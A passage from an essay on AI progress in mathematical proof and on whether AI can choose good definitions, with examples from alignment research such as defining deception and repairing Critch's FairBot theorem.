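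Tao (2026), in *Math 2.0*, explains that mathematics suits AI well because a computer can check a proof, a proof requires no data from the physical world, and AI developers have a large, high-quality literature to train on. He thinks proofs, once scarce, are becoming abundant, although most problems at the frontier remain unsolved. AI does much worse on tasks that depend on subjective judgement or contact with the world.

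If an open problem can be stated exactly, its age and fame are therefore now poor guides to how long it will stay open. If alignment researchers had a definition of deception and needed only a hard theorem about it, they could be fairly optimistic. But as with the Yang–Mills proof, the computer checks only the statement it is given. The Lean proof establishes that one exotic sphere exists, while the accompanying papers argue that there are infinitely many. People could trust a proof that a system never deceives its users without reading all 17 million lines, but they would have to read the definition of "deceives" very carefully.

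### Whether AI can choose definitions

Several mathematicians argued in 2026 that proving theorems was never their whole job. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes his second-best theorem as "shockingly easy to prove" once the preliminaries are right. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) expect mathematicians to focus more on understanding, judgement and vision as AI produces more of the results. Tao calls problem-solving a proxy for more valuable goals, and thinks it was a good proxy only while proofs were scarce. These are opinions about what people should do, and they leave open whether AI could also come up with good definitions.

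Levine's own experience is more direct evidence. One night in July 2026, an AI model wrote about 200 pages of open problems in AI safety while he slept. He asked a second model to check whether each problem was open, well posed and plausibly relevant, and the ones that passed became the start of his repository. The models could evidently turn existing concepts into exact questions quickly. But they had summaries of about a hundred papers to draw on, and Levine supplied the structure of the project. The problems he published mostly use definitions that people had already proposed, such as the learning coefficient.

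The second model also found the gap in Andrew Critch's published argument that two FairBots can cooperate even with a limit on the length of the proofs they consider. It proposed a repair, and Critch corrected the hypothesis of his theorem. Making this kind of repair is closer to choosing a definition than writing a proof is, because someone had to change the theorem's conditions without losing its point, although Critch had already decided what that point was.

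Choosing a definition is harder to train for than proving a theorem, because there is no agreed way to score a definition. The proofs of late 2026 are therefore weak evidence about how soon AI will be good at choosing definitions. Even if AI becomes good at this, theorists may not gain time, because better AI could also speed up development of the systems they are trying to understand.

Researchers can make part of the choice well specified. For example, they could give a model the four versions of the car sale, say which ones should count as deception for a particular purpose, and list the properties that a good definition should have. The model could then look for a definition that meets every requirement, or for a proof that none exists. Logical induction grew out of a similar list. If the model proved that the requirements conflict, people would have to give one up or separate two meanings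 of the word, as Carnap did with "confirms". If it found many suitable definitions, people would need more cases to choose between them. Someone would still have to decide what belongs on the list, and a definition that met every requirement could fail on a case that nobody had thought to include.
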